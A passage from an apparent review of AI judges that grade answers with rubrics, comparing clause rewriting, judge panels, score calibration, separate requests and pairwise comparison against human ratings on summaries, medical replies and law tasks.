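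An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, which was never given human ratings, first split each rubric into small clauses. The five judges then gave a verdict on every clause for a development sample, about a fifth of the texts. Han and Kim calculated how often the ten pairs of judges disagreed on each clause. For each quality being scored, such as coherence, the editor rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to half of them and at most five. Its prompt included the texts that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. The new clause could include a clear pass and a clear fail as examples if all five judges had agreed on them.

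Almost any edit might help, so as a control the editor also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the remaining ones. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, measures and selection rules before the main experiment, but recorded them in their own version-controlled file rather than an external registry. They would count a change in agreement among the judges as an effect only if alpha changed by at least 0.05 and the confidence interval excluded zero.

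The judges used six versions of each rubric to score news summaries from SummEval, medical replies from HealthBench and chatbot replies from the USR dataset. The experiment took 129,770 requests. The table shows how much agreement changed.

| Comparison | News summaries | Medical replies | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among judges, compared with the original rubric | +0.069 | −0.012 | +0.027 |
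| Among judges, compared with random edits | +0.074 | +0.003 | +0.007 |
| With human ratings, compared with the original rubric | −0.007 | −0.023 | +0.005 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for the summaries, macro F1 for the medical replies and Spearman correlation for the chatbot replies, so the values in the last row aren't comparable across columns.

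Only the two gains on the news summaries met the standard for an effect. Choosing the disputed clauses clearly mattered there, since rewriting random ones barely changed agreement among the judges. But the judges came no closer to the experts. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain is still possible.

The random edits matched human ratings slightly better than the targeted ones on all three datasets, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. Each confidence interval includes zero, so these differences may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that more agreement among judges means more agreement with people.

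A likely reason is that the editor could see where the judges read a clause differently, but not which reading the human raters had used. The SummEval experts, for example, didn't seem to mark summaries down for being all in lower case. If two of five judges penalise the missing capitals, an edit that tells all five to do so would make them unanimous but move the other three away from the experts.

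Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses and a small set of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean. Nagl cites some support from essay scoring, where rubrics refined against human-scored answers did as well as detailed rubrics written by people.

The results on the other two datasets are less informative. The edits to the medical rubric changed only five of 34 criteria, which applied to 15% of the test items, so even a large improvement on those items would barely have changed the total. In addition, the editor and three of the judges were Claude models, which may interpret a rewritten clause in similar ways.

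Han and Kim also had the editor rewrite each rubric once without telling it where the judges disagreed. They told it not to add requirements, and its rewrites changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset. This fits the suspicion that the elaborated criteria in *ResearchRubrics* did harm by changing the requirements. Presenting the original rubric as a list of clauses lowered agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.556 on the summaries, which is slight further evidence against splitting.

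An alternative is to delete the disputed items. Han and Kim cite a method, CalibratedRubric, that does this and brought scores closer to human labels on a set of legal answers. Deleting an item avoids making the judges apply the wrong reading of it, but the rubric then no longer tests what the item covered, and the hardest items to judge may be the most important.

A few test answers are enough to catch some wording problems. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user follow-up questions. In a trial before the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a reply that consisted entirely of such questions. It correctly explained that the reply failed the criterion, but then returned a verdict of "true", meaning that the criterion was met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply. Phrasing the criterion without the negation might prevent this mistake.

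### Extra judges, calibration and separate requests

Panels, calibration and separate requests leave the rubric alone and change how researchers use the judge. Each corrects a different error.

Using a panel of judges reduces random variation and the effect of differences in how harshly judges score. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, averaging one score from each of five randomly chosen judges would cut the typical error from about 98 points to about 44 (98/√5). Asking one judge repeatedly would reduce it far less. But a panel can't remove errors that all the judges share.

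Al Zubaer and colleagues graded the German exams with two panels of three open-weight models each, with the scheme and the sample solution in the prompt. Using the middle of the three grades, the panel of large models raised kappa from 0.79 for its best member to 0.88 in public law, but only from 0.45 to 0.47 in criminal law. The panel of smaller models raised kappa in criminal law from 0.34 to 0.49 when it used the lowest of the three grades, but only to 0.37 when it used the middle one.

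Taking the lowest grade probably worked because these models were too generous. If so, it was a crude correction for leniency and would make a panel of harsh judges less accurate. Even with this rule, the panel gave 34% of the criminal-law answers a grade at least two points too high and 30% a grade at least two points too low. Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that the panels mainly exchanged one kind of error for another.

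Calibration corrects severity directly. Researchers have people grade a sample of answers, and then adjust the judge's scores to fit, often with a straight line:

$$\text{adjusted score} = a + b \times \text{score}$$

Here $a$ corrects a judge that is too harsh or too lenient overall, and $b$ corrects one that puts its scores too close together or too far apart. As long as $b$ is positive, the adjustment doesn't change the order of the answers or the correlation with experts. It can therefore help decide which answers meet a pass mark, but it can't help a judge that scores the wrong answer higher. Answers near the pass mark can still get the wrong result. Sunkavalli found that correcting Nova Lite's severity replaced many wrong fails with a smaller number of wrong passes.

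Nagl warns that fitting the weights of the criteria to human scores changes the standard, not just how the judge applies it. An examiner should approve such a change. The test has to use new answers, and new exams if the judge will grade new exams. Researchers also have to repeat the calibration whenever the developer updates the model.

Where several grades are defensible, Nagl recommends accepting any of them when validating an AI judge. Nagl cites a study in which judges chosen for their agreement with a single forced label performed up to 31% worse.

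Calibration data can also show which answers people should grade. The judge grades the answers where its confidence is high, and people grade the rest. This can keep the average error low, but it may reduce human grading only modestly. In one calculus exam that Nagl describes, people had to grade about 70% of the items to keep the results as accurate as human grading.

Scoring each criterion in a separate request reduces the halo effect. In Sunkavalli's audit, it roughly halved the correlation between a judge's errors on different criteria. It doesn't change the judge's severity or supply knowledge the judge lacks. There is less evidence that it brings scores closer to human ones. Han and Kim cite a study by Huynh and colleagues of essay scoring and instruction following, in which separate requests, examples and added context tended to help, while more complex rubrics did harm.

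### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Some experts may find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to fill in a rubric. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practising attorneys (median experience 10 years) and 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as drafting an email about a merger or finding weaknesses in a motion. Other legal experts had written a rubric for each task.

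To compare two grading methods, the researchers needed a standard that came from neither. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", with 50 versions of each answer at each level. The prompt set the level for six qualities at once: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance.

For each task, an attorney received one answer from each of the three levels, without being told which was which. The attorney either scored all three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed, and then switched methods for the next task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. Yang and colleagues averaged the rubric scores for each level and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the comparisons into a ranking.

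| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Higher level wins in a single pair | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations make the gap look larger than it is for an individual attorney. With three levels, a task's correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and negative for any worse order. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Pooling the comparisons therefore produced a nearly perfect ranking from modest individual accuracy. It did little for the rubric scores, which were barely better than chance before pooling.

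Most of the rubric items didn't distinguish between the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on the same item, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics were still largely relevant, since 80% of a sample of 84 items matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A different rubric might have done better.

AI judges showed the same pattern. Yang and colleagues tested eight, and all of them picked the higher level more often when they compared answers directly. These are three of the results:

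| Grader | Higher level wins, comparisons | Higher level wins, rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a program that always chose the longer answer would have beaten every human and AI judge. The results therefore don't show that Claude Opus 4.8 is a better judge of legal work than the attorneys.

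Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length in a follow-up with 12 of the attorneys. They kept the excellent answer from each of 300 earlier pairs and had the model rewrite the lower-level answer to be longer than the excellent one. The share of pairs in which the attorneys preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If length helps the longer answer as much as it hurts the shorter one, and nothing else changed, then

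$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

where $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ is the effect of everything else. This gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for the rest, so about two-thirds of the attorneys' original advantage over chance went with length. The estimate is rough: the share left for everything else could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

The attorneys may have been right to prefer longer answers, since a longer analysis may cover more of the law. Rewriting the lower-level answers may also have made them better, not just longer. If so, the label "excellent" isn't a reliable standard, and neither is any score based on it. Another reason for doubt is that the most experienced attorneys, those with at least 20 years of practice, chose the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 50.6% with the rubric.

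GPT-5.4's rubric scores suggest that the rubric may have caught faults that the comparisons missed. From the lowest level to the highest, its average positive points rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its average deductions for faults such as invented or irrelevant material rose from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The excellent answers therefore had the lowest average total, 7.3, against 7.5 for the intermediate ones. Either GPT-5.4 deducted points unfairly or the longer answers contained more faults. The experiment can't show which, because it has no independent record of the faults.

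The prompt also made all six qualities rise and fall together. A real legal memo might be thorough but imprecise, and comparing it with a short, exact one is harder. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4, but no people, judge 1,500 pairs of answers that were each strong in some qualities and weak in others. Comparisons kept a similar advantage, picking the answer with the higher average level 58% of the time, against 45% for the rubric.

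A comparison also can't replace a grade. Choosing the better of two answers doesn't show whether both deserve to fail, and a rank of 40th out of 60 doesn't tell a student what was missing. German exam law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, and Nagl argues that a preference alone doesn't provide them. A judge can compare answers using a rubric and give reasons, but on the American law exams this did no better than scoring each answer with the rubric.

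Comparisons are better suited to ranking models than to deciding whether one answer is good enough. Even for ranking, researchers should check how often the judge picks the longer answer.

### Strength of the evidence

The last column of this table concerns agreement with human graders, not agreement among judges.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Evidence that it brings scores closer to human ones |
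|---|---|---|
| Task-specific rubric or scheme | The judge doesn't know what an answer needs or what each part is worth | Fairly strong for law exams, but one model got worse |
| Splitting into yes-or-no items | Vague levels and overall impressions | Mixed, and coarser labels explain some of the gains |
| Short examples in the criteria | Uncertainty about what counts | Limited: gains of 1 to 4 points in one study |
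| AI-written elaboration | Vague wording | Negative in one study |
| Rewriting disputed clauses without human labels | Judges read a clause differently | No detectable gain on three datasets |
| Panel of judges | Random variation and differences in severity | Moderate, with gains in kappa from 0.01 to 0.15; shared errors remain |
| Calibration on human scores | Severity | Good for average scores, but it can't improve the ranking |
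| Separate requests | Halo | Good for reducing halo, limited for matching human scores |
| Pairwise comparison | Unclear or shifting scales | Strong for recovering constructed levels, but length may explain most of it |
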